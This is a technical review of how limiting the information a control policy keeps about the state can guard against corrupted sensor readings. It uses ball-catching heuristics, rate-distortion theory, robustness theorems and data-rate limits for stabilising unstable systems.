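# Limiting the information a control policy keeps, as a defence against corrupted observations

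## The problem and the information penalty

A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and chooses actions, such as a thermostat, an autopilot, or the software that moves a robot arm. Its policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers design or train a policy for sensors that behave in a certain way, but in use the sensors often behave differently. For example, glare can obscure a camera's view, a radio link can drop packets, or an intruder can alter a video feed. A policy that relies heavily on its readings can then fail badly, even if it performed well in the laboratory.

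One proposed defence is to limit how much information the policy keeps about the true state of the world. The designer adds a penalty to the control objective for every bit kept, so that the policy keeps a detail only if it improves performance by more than the penalty. Engineers had limited a controller's information before, mainly because the information had to cross a communication network. *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2018) proposed using the penalty to make policies robust to sensor errors that the designer has not modelled.

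### Two ways to catch a ball

The motivating example is the gaze heuristic, a rule for catching a ball in flight. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) describes a player who watches the ball, runs, and adjusts the running speed to keep the angle of gaze (between the ground and the line from eye to ball) constant. This works once the ball is high in the air. Earlier in the flight, the player must run so that the ball's image rises at a constant rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind the player, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. The player does not need to estimate launch speed, wind, spin or landing point.

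Alternatively, the player can estimate the ball's position and velocity, use a model of its flight to predict where it will land, and head there.

Whether people use the angle rule is disputed, though for an engineer this matters less than what the rule is robust to. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six skilled catchers facing a bowling machine about 45 metres away. The catchers ran so that the tangent of the gaze angle rose at a nearly constant rate. Unless they had only a metre or two to cover, they were still moving when they caught the ball, which suggests they did not know in advance where it would land. But Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, put catchers in virtual reality and raised or lowered gravity by 10%. A gravity-based prediction reproduced the resulting shift in the catchers' paths, and the angle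 rule did not.

Observation corruption is any change in the readings that the policy was not designed or trained to handle. There are four kinds, and they affect the two catchers differently.

Random noise adds an error to each reading regardless of what the policy does. In *No free lunch in ball catching*, Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018) simulated a catcher that follows the angle rule and one that predicts where the ball will land, and found that heavy noise hurt the angle rule more. The rule depends on how fast the angle changes, and taking differences between successive readings amplifies their errors, whereas a predictor can use its flight model to average many readings. The simulated noise also affected the ball's path and the runner's motors, so the result is not purely about sensing. The angle rule did better when the ball met air resistance that the predictor's model left out,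 because the predictor ran to the wrong place. The rule's reputation for robustness therefore rests on coping with a wrong model of the world. That is a different problem from corrupted observations, so the rule is a poor example of robustness to noisy sensors.

Readings can go missing when the ball passes out of view or a data link fails. A predictor can use its model to estimate the ball's path until the ball reappears, but the angle rule has no angle to hold constant. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, computed near-optimal behaviour for a simulated catcher with a limited field of view. The known angle rules emerged when the catcher had time to watch the ball throughout. When the ball was so fast that the catcher had to turn away and sprint, the policy no longer followed those rules and relied partly on prediction.

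Changing the scenery, such as the wall behind the ball, doesn't change the task. It shouldn't affect either catcher, provided that something still finds the ball in the image. But it may well affect a policy that has learned directly from pixels, because nothing in ordinary training stops the policy's actions from depending on the wall's appearance. Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) designed a ball-catching task around this problem in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*.

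In worst-case tampering, an adversary picks the most damaging change within a set size limit. The adversary can disrupt the angle rule just by adding a slight acceleration to the ball's apparent rise. For the predictor, a bias of one metre per second in the estimated velocity three seconds before landing moves the computed landing point by three metres.

### Acting on partial information

At each time step t, a partially observed control problem has a true state x, an observation y from the sensors, an action u chosen by the policy, and a cost c(x,u) that measures how bad the state and action are. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. For the fielder, x contains the positions and velocities of the fielder and the ball, y is the image on the retina, u is a push of the legs, and the cost is the distance between fielder and ball when the ball lands. The aim is to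 find a policy that minimizes the expected total cost.

The policies considered here have two stages. An encoder turns the observation y, and sometimes its own earlier output, into a representation z. The second stage turns z into the action u. Either stage may be random. In the gaze heuristic, z is a single number, the rate at which the ball's image rises.

Standard practice also has two stages, but the first estimates the entire state x, and the second chooses an action as if that estimate were true. The separation principle is the theorem that this division loses no performance when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian, the costs are quadratic and the designer has described the noise correctly. An estimator designed for accurate readings will give bad ones too much weight.

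The division can go wrong outside those conditions, even with a correct description of the noise. Pacelli and Majumdar illustrate this with a robot on a row of five cells, where cell 3 is the goal and cell 5 is a pit of lava. The robot is in cell 4, but its information gives a 30% chance of cell 1, 40% of cell 2 and 30% of cell 4. The best single guess is cell 2, where the correct move is right, onto the goal. From cell 4, the same move ends in the lava. A robot that weighed all three possibilities would make the better choice and go left, so the error comes from discarding the uncertainty, not from estimating as such.

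In nonlinear problems, actions can also change the quality of later observations. In the model of Belousov and colleagues, a runner sees the ball's position less accurately the further it is from the centre of gaze, and moves more slowly when looking backwards. Where to look therefore depends on what the runner needs to know and how much speed would be lost by looking there. A designer who builds the estimator and the controller separately cannot weigh one against the other.

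### Measuring what the policy keeps

Penalizing information requires a way to measure it. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(x), which is the average of −log p(x). Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one bit is 0.693 nats. If a ball is equally likely to land in any of four zones, its landing zone has an entropy of 2 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) measures how far a distribution p departs from a distribution q. It is the average of log(p/q) under p. A coin that always lands heads has a divergence of 1 bit from a fair coin.

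Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

I(x;z) = H(x) − H(x|z) = D( p(x,z) ‖ p(x)p(z) ).

The second form is the divergence between how x and z occur together and how they would occur if they were independent. If z records only whether the ball will land in front or behind, and two of the four zones lie on each side, then I(x;z) is 1 bit out of a possible 2. If z also gets the side wrong 11% of the time, I(x;z) falls to about half a bit. An encoder can therefore reduce I(x;z) by dropping a detail or by making it randomly wrong some of the time.

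By the data-processing inequality, if z depends on x only through y, then I(x;z) cannot exceed I(x;y). For example, sharpening a blurred photograph adds no information about the scene. The inequality also applies between representation and action, so a cap on I(x;z) also limits how much information the current action can carry about the current state. In this sense, the penalty weakens the link between sensing and acting.

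### The objective and its two extremes

The designer looks for the encoder and the action map that minimise

the sum over t of E[c(x,u)] + λ·I(x;z),

where λ is the price per unit of information. Pacelli and Majumdar write 1/β for this price in 2018; in 2020 they multiply the cost by β instead, which comes to the same thing. Some variants charge for I(y;z), the information kept about the raw observation, a choice with consequences for policies that work from images.

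With λ near zero, the information penalty is negligible and the result is the ordinary policy. With λ very large, the representation becomes independent of the state and the policy is effectively open-loop. It acts without using observations, so neither corrupted nor accurate readings affect it. Pacelli and Majumdar obtained such a policy in the lava problem by setting λ to 1,000. Because the robot ignores its faulty sensor, it never enters the lava. It moves left three times, which puts it in cell 1 wherever it began, then moves right twice and stays on the goal.

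A simple example, solvable by hand, shows what happens between the extremes. A ball is equally likely to land in front of a fielder or behind, and the fielder must step forward or back. A wrong step gives a loss of 1 and a right step a loss of 0. The encoder reports the wrong side with probability ε and the correct side otherwise. Minimising ε + λ·I(x;z), with information in nats, gives ε = 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)).

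| λ | Information kept (bits) | Wrong steps, sound sensor | Wrong steps, sensor always reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 2% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 44% | 56% |

Here the penalty improves performance with a reversed sensor by as much as it reduces nominal performance, meaning performance with the readings the designer expected. If the sensor reverses only a fraction p of its readings, the rate of wrong steps is p + ε(1 − 2p), so the penalised fielder does worse than the ordinary one for any p below one half. This is because the problem contains a single bit and the task needs it. For the penalty to be useful, there must be details the policy can drop without losing performance, or a cautious course of action that succeeds tolerably well whatever the state, as in the lava problem.

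Another limit is that mutual information is an average over the conditions for which the designer computed it. A small I(x;z) under those conditions does not by itself restrict how the encoder responds to an observation it has never encountered, and an adversary will look for such observations. Pacelli and Majumdar argue that a policy closer to open-loop is less sensitive to changes in the sensors. They support this intuition with a bound on expected cost, but the bound holds only under certain conditions.

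The same problem has a second form, which is often easier to think about: find the policy that keeps the least information while its expected cost stays below a limit. λ is the reciprocal of the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the information needed falls as the limit rises. A looser limit corresponds to a higher λ. Pacelli and Majumdar chose λ in a similar way in their 2018 simulations. They solved the problem for ten values of β and, among the policies whose expected cost was acceptable, kept the one with the highest λ. A value of λ means little outside its own problem, since doubling every cost doubles the λ that yields a given policy.

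### A rate-distortion problem under another name

Both papers have "information bottlenecks" in their titles. Strictly, the penalty belongs to rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, as Pacelli and Majumdar acknowledge in a footnote. They keep the word "bottleneck" because the encoder restricts the flow of information from state to action.

Rate-distortion theory studies how to compress a signal s into a representation z. A distortion function d(s,z), fixed in advance, measures how bad it is to represent s by z. The problem is to minimise I(s;z) while keeping the average distortion below a limit. Replacing the signal with the state and the distortion with the control cost gives the second form of the penalty.

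Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, argued that the right distortion function is rarely available. For example, nobody can write down which components of a speech signal matter to a listener. But there may be a second variable r, such as a transcript of the words, that determines what is relevant. To compress the signal s while keeping its information about r, their method minimises λ·I(s;z) − I(z;r), in the present notation. The method doesn't require a distortion function, but its solution behaves as if the distortion were the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of r from s and from z. *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck* (2022) accordingly treats the bottleneck as a rate-distortion problem with that distortion. A control problem needs no such r, because the designer has already specified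 the cost function.

The kinship shows in the mathematics. In Pacelli and Majumdar's discrete case, the best encoder picks each z with a probability proportional to

q(z)·exp(−(expected cost from now on, given x and z)/λ),

where q(z) is how often z occurs overall. Tishby and colleagues give the classical rate-distortion solution in the same exponential form, with d(s,z) in place of the expected cost. The fielder's ε above is an instance of it. Control adds a difficulty, though. The cost from now on depends on what the policy will do later, and the states that occur depend on what it did before, so the "distortion" and the "signal" both shift as the designer improves the policy. The standard algorithm for the classical problem, which alternates between updating q(z) and updating the encoder, provably converges. Pacelli and Majumdar's alternating algorithm has no such guarantee, though they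 report good solutions in practice.

The choice between a cost and a relevance variable also affects what survives compression. In *Observations Meet Actions*, Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) study policies that face a hidden condition, such as an unknown load on a robot, and distinguish two standards for a representation. It is observation-sufficient if it preserves all the information the readings contain about the condition, and control-sufficient if some policy using it can do as well as one that is given the condition. Suppose a gripper should squeeze equally hard for loads of two and three kilograms. A bottleneck with the load as its relevance variable rewards distinguishing the two loads, whereas a control cost with an information penalty favours discarding the difference, because keeping it adds to the penalty without improving control.

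## What has been proved about robustness

Three theorems published between 2018 and 2021 are attempts to formalize the idea that a policy keeping little information about the state should lose little when its sensors go wrong. None of them relies on the amount of information alone, and a simple example shows that none could. Suppose a robot's representation z changes only when the camera shows one particular image, which appears about once in a million time steps and makes the robot shut down. Because z hardly ever varies, I(x;z) is at most about 0.00002 bits. But a broken or hijacked camera that shows this image all the time would keep the robot shut down.

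Each theorem therefore needs some further condition, and its value depends mostly on whether a designer can check that condition.

### A bound for small departures

Pacelli and Majumdar's 2018 theorem compares two versions of one control system. In the clean version, the encoder reads the true state. In the corrupted version, the policy must estimate the representation z from sensor readings that may contain unmodelled errors. Let p be the joint distribution of state, representation and action at some time step in the clean system, and p̃ the corresponding distribution in the corrupted system.

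The proof needs one tool, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function f,

E_p̃[f] ≤ log E_p[exp(f)] + D(p̃‖p).

The inequality limits how much the average of f can rise when p is replaced by p̃, and the limit depends on how far apart the two distributions are. Reweighting p by exp(f) and normalising gives a third distribution, p*. The divergence D(p̃‖p*) equals D(p̃‖p) − E_p̃[f] + log E_p[exp(f)]. Since a divergence is never negative, rearranging gives the inequality.

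When f is the cost c, the first term on the right becomes the entropic risk, ρ(c) = log E_p[exp(c)], a measure long used in robust control. It is never below the average cost, and it weights bad outcomes heavily. A cost that is 10 in one run out of a thousand and 0 otherwise has an average of 0.01 but an entropic risk of about 3.1. Pacelli and Majumdar acknowledge that the measure can be too cautious when disasters are rare.

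Their theorem adds a condition. If

D(p̃‖p) ≤ λ·I(x;z)

at every time step, then the expected total cost in the corrupted system is at most the sum over time of ρ(c) + λ·I(x;z). This sum looks like the objective the designer minimises, with entropic risk in place of average cost. Pacelli and Majumdar treat the average as a linear approximation to the risk, so that solving the penalised problem approximately minimises an upper bound on the cost under corruption.

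The proof does not use any property of the mutual information. The theorem still holds if λ·I(x;z) is replaced by any number d in both the condition and the conclusion. A corruption that moves the system by d nats raises the cost to at most ρ(c) + d, however much information the policy keeps. The theorem therefore assumes the result one would like to prove, that a system whose policy has small I(x;z) moves only a little when its sensors fail.

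The premise is also awkward to check. Computing D(p̃‖p) requires knowing how the corrupted system behaves, and a designer who knows that can compute its expected cost directly. The divergence is also infinite whenever the corrupted system reaches a situation that the clean one never does. For example, if a robot sometimes enters the lava with a bad sensor but never does in normal operation, the condition fails for every finite λ.

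A stronger penalty lowers I(x;z), which makes the bound look better, but it can also reduce the allowance λ·I(x;z), so that the bound covers fewer faults. An example is the fielder who must step forward or back, and whose encoder errs with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)). Suppose the sensor always reports the wrong side.

| λ | Allowance, λ·I(x;z), in nats | Divergence caused by the reversed sensor, in nats |
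|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.151 | 3.856 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.0310 | 0.0311 |
| 8 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 |

The allowance shrinks as the penalty grows, but in this problem the divergence shrinks faster, so the condition is met once λ passes roughly 4. By then the fielder is almost guessing, with 44% wrong steps on a sound sensor. At λ = 5, the theorem caps the rate of wrong steps under reversal at 60%. The true rate is 55%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

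The theorem gives better results for milder faults. If the sensor reverses only one reading in ten, the condition already holds at λ = 0.25. The theorem then guarantees that at most 18% of steps are wrong; the true rate is 11%. So it can give a useful bound for a mild fault that someone has already described, but this does not establish robustness to unmodelled noise.

### The 2020 restatement

Pacelli and Majumdar restated the theorem in their 2020 paper on learned policies. The clean system is now the training environment, and the entropic risk comes in a rescaled form, λ·log E_p[exp(c/λ)]. As λ grows, this version approaches the ordinary average cost. The condition on the divergence is unchanged. The conclusion, in the present notation, is that the expected cost under corruption is at most the sum over time of

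λ·log E_p[exp(c/λ)] + I(x;z).

This would be a strong result because, with a large λ, the first term is close to nominal performance and the second is small, so corruption could barely reduce performance.

But the rescaling contains an error. Putting c/λ into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and multiplying through by λ turns the divergence term into λ·D(p̃‖p). The condition allows D(p̃‖p) to be as large as λ·I(x;z), so the last term should be λ²·I(x;z). The printed bound therefore follows only when λ is at most 1. Pacelli and Majumdar ran their experiments with λ between 5 and 100, where the correct information term is 25 to 10,000 times the printed one. The printed bound is the same in the preprint and the published proceedings.

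For larger λ the printed bound can be false, as it is in the fielder example with λ = 5 and a reversed sensor. The divergence is 0.020 nats and the allowance is 0.025, so the condition holds. The rescaled risk is 0.475 and I(x;z) is 0.005, so the printed bound is 0.48, but the true cost is 0.55. With λ² in place, the bound rises to 0.60, which is correct.

The remaining slack does not come from the inequality itself either. The inequality holds for any rescaling of the cost, so the designer can choose the one that gives the lowest bound. Multiplying the cost by about 0.45 before applying the inequality lowers the fielder's bound to 0.56.

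The slip does not affect the paper's simulations, which measured performance directly, but it means the theorem is not a guarantee for the policies in them. The bound also requires an overestimate of I(x;z), and a footnote in the paper notes that the neural estimator used in training tends to underestimate it.

### Differential privacy

In *Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy*, Pacelli and Majumdar (2021) wrote that the assumptions of their earlier theorem make it "difficult to interpret practically", and they tried a different approach.

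Differential privacy comes from statistics. A hospital, for example, can add randomness to the results it publishes about its patients, so that they come out nearly the same whichever individuals are in the data and nobody can work backwards to one person. Pacelli and Majumdar apply the idea to a controller, treating the state as the sensitive data and the action as the published result. They want a slightly different state to lead to nearly the same distribution of actions. Their purpose is robustness rather than secrecy, since an action that hardly depends on small changes in the state will also hardly depend on small errors in the state estimate.

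Formally, let π(u|x) be the probability that the controller picks action u in state x, and let x̂ be an estimate of x. The metric form of differential privacy requires that, for every action,

log π(u|x) − log π(u|x̂) ≤ a constant × d(x,x̂),

where d measures the distance between two states. If the right-hand side is 0.1, no action can be more than about 10% likelier in one state than in the other.

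A controller with this property arises from an information penalty. Start from a default distribution of actions π₀(u) that ignores the state, and charge the controller λ for each nat by which its actions diverge from the default. Averaged over states, this charge is at least λ·I(x;u), and equal to it if the default matches the overall frequency of each action. The optimal solution is the Gibbs controller:

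π(u|x) is proportional to π₀(u)·exp(−c(x,u)/λ).

It prefers cheap actions, but only as sharply as λ allows. The encoder in the discrete problem has the same exponential form.

If the cost of each action changes by at most l per unit of distance between states, then replacing x with x̂ changes the exponential by a factor of at most exp(l·d/λ), and the normalising constant by at most the same factor. The Gibbs controller is therefore private, with constant 2l/λ. Raising λ makes the action depend less on the estimate, which matches the intuition about information.

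The single-step theorem bounds the extra cost of acting on x̂ rather than on x. It is at most

λ·E[ exp( 2·l·d(x,x̂)/λ + D(π(·|x)‖π₀) ) ].

The proof first uses privacy to replace the distribution of costs under the faulty estimate with the distribution under the true state, which introduces the first exponential factor. It then bounds the probability that the cost exceeds its nominal average by b, and adds up this probability over all positive b. A multi-step version has the same form, with the terms 2·l·d summed over the steps in the exponent.

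Unlike the 2018 theorem, this one uses quantities a designer can obtain: the size of the estimator's errors, the steepness of the cost and the controller's own behaviour under accurate state information. But the bounds it gives are disappointing. When an estimation error can change the cost of any action by at most 1 (l·d = 1), the bound is λ·exp(2/λ), even without the divergence term, which could only make it worse. This is 7.4 at λ = 1, falls to its minimum of about 5.4 at λ = 2, and rises to 12 at λ = 10 and 102 at λ = 100.

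So as the controller's information goes to zero, the bound grows without limit, while the true loss goes to zero because an open-loop controller performs equally well with any estimate. With perfect sensors there is no estimation error and therefore no loss, but the bound is still at least λ. Both gaps come from the last step of the proof, which adds up the chances of doing worse than average but leaves out the chances of doing better.

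The ordinary controller, with no penalty, picks the action with the lowest cost according to the estimate. Moving from the estimate to the true state changes the cost of that action by at most 1, and the cost of the truly best action by at most 1, so the controller's choice can be worse than the best by at most 2. This elementary argument guarantees 2 without a penalty, while the theorem's best guarantee with one is 5.4, so the theorem doesn't show that limiting information helps.

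The definition of privacy gives a better bound with a shorter proof. If no action becomes more than exp(2·l·d/λ) times as likely, the expected value of a non-negative cost rises by at most that factor. With l·d = 1 and λ = 20, the cost under faulty estimates is at most 10.5% above the controller's own nominal cost, and this margin shrinks toward zero as λ grows. For the fielder at λ = 5, the normalising constant is the same on both sides, so the factor is only exp(1/λ), or 1.22. Multiplying the nominal 45% of wrong steps by 1.22 gives 55%, exactly the rate under a reversed sensor. This is the clearest sense in which a penalised controller is provably insensitive to what it senses, but the guarantee is relative to the controller's own nominal cost, which the penalty may already have raised.

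These results depend on costs that vary smoothly with the state. When the costs of some actions change steeply, Pacelli and Majumdar set a limit l on the steepness and exclude the actions that exceed it. The theorem then holds only with a certain probability, and its averages omit the excluded actions, which may well be the dangerous ones. Their formula for the probability of failure is also pessimistic. It gives 63% in the example with λ = 2, even when every action qualifies and privacy is certain. The cost jumps at a cliff edge or a wall, so no finite l is large enough. The theorem therefore doesn't cover one of the paper's simulations, in which a robot steers through gaps in a barrier and collisions have infinite cost. Pacelli and Majumdar left open how tight their bounds are.

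### Losing the sensor altogether

The third result concerns missing readings. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, worked in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error to collect reward. Alongside the encoder, they train a predictor that guesses the next representation from the current representation and action. The policy pays only for the surprise, meaning the amount by which the encoder's output departs from the prediction:

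log (probability of z under the encoder) − log (probability of z under the predictor).

A representation that the policy could have foreseen costs nothing. Let C be the expected total charge over an episode, in nats.

Because the policy has a predictor, it can carry on with no observations at all, feeding each predicted representation into the next prediction. This is its open-loop version. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the open-loop version's expected return, or total reward, falls short of the ordinary version's by at most

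R_max·√(C/2),

where R_max is the largest return any episode can produce.

The argument is short. Both versions face the same world and use the same map from z to actions. They differ only in where z comes from, so when one computes the divergence between their distributions over whole episodes, everything cancels except the charge for surprise, which totals C. Pinsker's inequality then converts a divergence of C into a difference of at most √(C/2) in the probability of any event. If returns lie between 0 and R_max, the expected returns can differ by no more than R_max times that. (The printed proof drops a factor of two at one step, but for non-negative returns the result stands.)

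Here the information term removes the need to assume that the open-loop system stays close to the ordinary one, because it measures how close they are. The bound also gives the right result in the extreme case, where a policy with C = 0 loses nothing.

However, the bound quickly becomes uninformative. Once C reaches 2 nats, √(C/2) is 1 and the permitted loss is the entire return. Some of the policies in the paper use only 0.3 bits (0.21 nats) per observation, but they still reach 2 nats after about ten observations. Eysenbach and colleagues make the same point about long tasks. They discount future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, which is equivalent to giving each episode a 1% chance of ending at every step and an average length of 100 steps. The bound is then informative only if the policy uses less than 0.02 nats per step on average. A policy that uses 0.3 bits per step exceeds this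 tenfold, and its permitted loss is 3.2 times R_max. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of R_max, the policy could use no more than 0.02 nats over the whole episode.

Another result in the same paper shows that replacing the reward with its logarithm in the training objective gives a lower bound on the open-loop return. This bound is always positive but small. For a policy at 0.3 bits with the same discount and a constant reward of 1, it is less than a billionth of the ordinary return.

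The argument is more useful when readings go missing occasionally, as on a link that drops a few packets, than when they are all missing. Suppose each reading goes missing independently with probability r, and the policy fills the gap with its prediction. The divergence is then at most r·C, and the loss at most R_max·√(r·C/2). With 1% of readings missing, the policy at 0.3 bits is guaranteed to lose at most 32% of R_max. This bound is loose, but it stays informative until almost one reading in ten is missing.

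### Bounds from 2026

Later theoretical work has mostly addressed different questions. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) derives an upper limit on robustness, rather than a guarantee, for vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Tai defines capability as the mutual information between the policy's action and an expert's. Robustness is the mutual information between the policy's actions with and without an attack, minus the information the unattacked action carries about the attack. The sum of capability and robustness cannot exceed the entropy of the expert's action plus the mutual information between the clean and the attacked image.

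For OpenVLA, a widely used open model, the ceiling is about 5,000 nats when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. The expert's actions account for about 26 of those nats, and the model's measured capability is around 7.5. Tai acknowledges that the bound is loose by about a thousand nats, and gives a version specific to the model's encoder that lowers the ceiling to between 86 and 142 nats for a stronger attack.

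Tai's proof limits capability by the first term of the ceiling and robustness by the second, separately. It doesn't show that one must fall as the other rises, although Tai presents the ceiling as a fixed budget within which a designer must trade capability against robustness. The definition of robustness also conflicts with the idea behind the information penalty. A policy that always takes the same action is immune to any attack on its sensors, but its robustness is zero under this definition because a constant action carries no information.

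*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) comes closer to providing what the 2018 theorem lacked. (A POMDP is a control problem with partial observations, like those considered here.) Its method takes a finished policy and a tolerable loss, and computes the largest change in the sensor model that keeps the worst-case loss within that limit. The designer therefore doesn't have to assume an allowance for corruption in advance. In the main version of the problem, the adversary chooses one altered sensor model and cannot switch to another. The method has no information term, so it can test a policy penalised for the information it keeps, but it does not explain why such a policy should do better.

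A third result applies to policies that learn their representation z by reconstructing the camera frame, as many image-based policies do. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) proves that if the frames are corrupted, a z that reconstructs them well must also carry information about the corruption. In the limit of perfect reconstruction, z keeps all the information the frame contains about which corruption is present.

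This matters for the choice between penalising I(x;z) and penalising I(y;z). When the encoder sees only the current observation,

I(y;z) = I(x;z) + I(y;z|x).

The last term is the information z keeps about the observation beyond the true state, such as glare or the pattern on a wall. A penalty on I(x;z) does not penalize that term. Pacelli and Majumdar considered penalizing I(y;z) in 2020 but decided against it because it did not fit their theorem and is harder to estimate for images. Since the theorem doesn't hold at the values of λ they used, only the difficulty of estimation still counts against penalizing I(y;z).

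### Which corruptions the proofs cover

Eysenbach and colleagues proved the firmest guarantee, which covers missing readings. It requires the policy to know that a reading is missing and use its prediction instead. The guarantee does not cover a dead camera that keeps sending black frames, because the encoder will treat those frames as observations.

For random noise, the privacy argument applies when costs are smooth and the designer can bound the error in the state estimate. The same argument extends to deliberate tampering, because privacy holds for every pair of states, whether chance or an adversary caused the wrong estimate. The bound depends on the size of the error after estimation. An attacker who imperceptibly changes a few pixels may shift an object's estimated position by a metre, and the bound then uses the one-metre error.

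Pacelli and Majumdar designed their image-based experiments to test changed scenery, which has the least theory behind it. The 2018 bound covers this case if the resulting divergence is small enough, but the designer can learn that only by testing the policy in the new scenery. The privacy bound assumes an estimator whose errors stay small when the background changes, and a policy that learns directly from pixels has no separate estimator to examine.

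## How much information a controller needs

Reducing the information in z usually worsens nominal performance, and no policy can control an unstable system with less than a certain amount of information. Control theorists established both facts while studying controllers that receive their measurements over slow communication links. The same mathematics applies when a designer limits the information on purpose.

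### The minimum for an unstable system

In an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on its end, small errors grow unless something corrects them. Suppose the error doubles at every time step, and the controller's information only narrows the state to an interval one metre wide. One step later the interval is two metres wide. Narrowing it back to one metre requires one bit of information, to identify which half contains the state. If the controller receives less than one bit per step, the interval grows without limit, and so does the error.

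The data-rate theorem extends this to any linear system x' = Ax + Bu + w, where x' is the next state and w is a random disturbance. The magnitudes of the eigenvalues μ of the matrix A are the factors by which the state grows or shrinks in different directions when the controller does nothing. To keep the state bounded, the controller must receive at least

R_min = the sum of log₂|μ| over all eigenvalues with |μ| ≥ 1

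bits per step. A system with growth factors 2, 1.2 and 0.3 needs 1 + 0.26 = 1.26 bits. The factor 0.3 adds nothing, because deviations in that direction die out by themselves.

According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016), the first proofs covered one-dimensional systems with bounded disturbances. Tatikonda and Mitter extended the result to several dimensions, and Nair and Evans extended it to unbounded disturbances.

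In that work the sensor is perfect and the link loses the information. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, proved the same minimum for a sensor that is itself noisy or distorted. Let h be the entropy of the unstable part of the state, given all past readings. The dynamics stretch the uncertainty and add R_min to h at each step. The new reading removes the information I it carries about the state:

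next h = h + R_min − I.

The controller's action does not change h, because a known push shifts the distribution without spreading it. If the average of I is below R_min, h grows without limit, which is impossible when the error has bounded variance. Random disturbances can only increase h, so the minimum still applies when they are present.

The argument makes no assumption about how the sensor works, so it also applies to damaged sensors. A linear sensor with additive Gaussian noise provides enough information as long as it registers every unstable direction, because a growing error becomes easier to distinguish from the noise. A sensor that saturates or loses readings can provide too little, and then no policy, however robust, will keep the system stable.

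Exceeding the minimum, R_min, is not always enough, because a reading can greatly reduce entropy and still leave two widely separated possibilities, which keeps the variance high. Li and colleagues therefore add a term for how far the controller's uncertainty departs from a Gaussian. For systems without disturbances, and under some regularity conditions, information above the sum of R_min and this term is sufficient.

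Other work assumes the designer knows less. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives limits that depend on how uncertain the system's parameters are as well as how unstable it is. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) handles unknown disturbances, and the data rate it requires can come arbitrarily close to the minimum if the designer tailors the encoding to A. For nonlinear systems, the literature review in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that holding the state at an equilibrium takes the same sum, computed from the linearised system. Stabilising a nonlinear system from any starting point is a fundamentally different problem.

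For an unstable system, a designer therefore cannot raise λ so far that the policy becomes open-loop. The minimum also limits which systems the guarantee of Eysenbach and colleagues for missing readings can cover. In tasks of about 100 steps, the guarantee allows only 0.02 nats per step, and any system whose errors grow by more than about 2% per step needs more than that.

### What further information buys

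Above the minimum, more information lowers the cost, but with diminishing returns. Kostina and Hassibi measure the information by directed information, the sum over time of

I(x₁…x_t ; u_t | u₁…u_{t−1}).

Each term counts what an action reveals about the states beyond what earlier actions have revealed. For a one-dimensional linear system with growth factor a, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost, the information needed to achieve an average cost b is exactly

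R(b) = log₂|a| + ½·log₂(1 + m/(b − b_min)).

Here b_min is the cost with unlimited information, and m is a constant that depends on the noise and the cost function. As the acceptable cost b grows, the information an unstable system needs falls towards the minimum in the data-rate theorem. As b approaches b_min, the information needed goes to infinity. In an example where the error doubles at each step, Kostina and Hassibi found that the cost rises massively below 1 nat per step, improves greatly between 1 and 3 nats, and barely improves beyond 3.

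A stable system needs no information to remain stable, but a little may greatly improve its performance. *Rationally Inattentive Control of Markov Processes* (Shafieepoorfard, Raginsky and Meyn, 2015) applies the economist Christopher Sims's idea of a decision-maker who chooses what to observe subject to a limit on mutual information. For one example, a barely stable system with a = 0.995, the paper's formulas give an average cost of 100 with no information, 6.1 with 0.1 nats per step, 1.79 with 1 nat and 1.61 with no limit. Limiting this controller to 1 nat per step therefore raises the average cost by only 11% compared with no limit.

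Shafieepoorfard and colleagues proposed two controllers for this problem. One adjusts its gain (how strongly it reacts to what it senses) to the information limit, while the other keeps the gain that is best with unlimited information. They report that the fixed gain does better at high information rates. But Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control*, conclude that the fixed gain is never optimal, and a direct calculation supports them. Both controllers add noise by the same rule and differ only in gain, and the adjusted gain minimises the cost at every rate. With 1 nat, the cost is 1.789 for the adjusted gain and 1.791 for the fixed gain, a difference small enough for a numerical error to reverse.

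Fox and Tishby studied systems with several dimensions and controllers that act only on the latest reading. Their solution assigns each direction of the state a value v, the control cost that information about that direction can save. The controller ignores any direction with v below λ and uses ½·log(v/λ) nats of information about each of the others. If the system is stable and λ is very high, the controller ignores every direction. As λ falls, it starts using information about the most valuable direction, then the next. The penalty is meant to produce this behaviour, so that the policy drops the least useful details first. However, the values depend on the policy, and the problem has many local optima.

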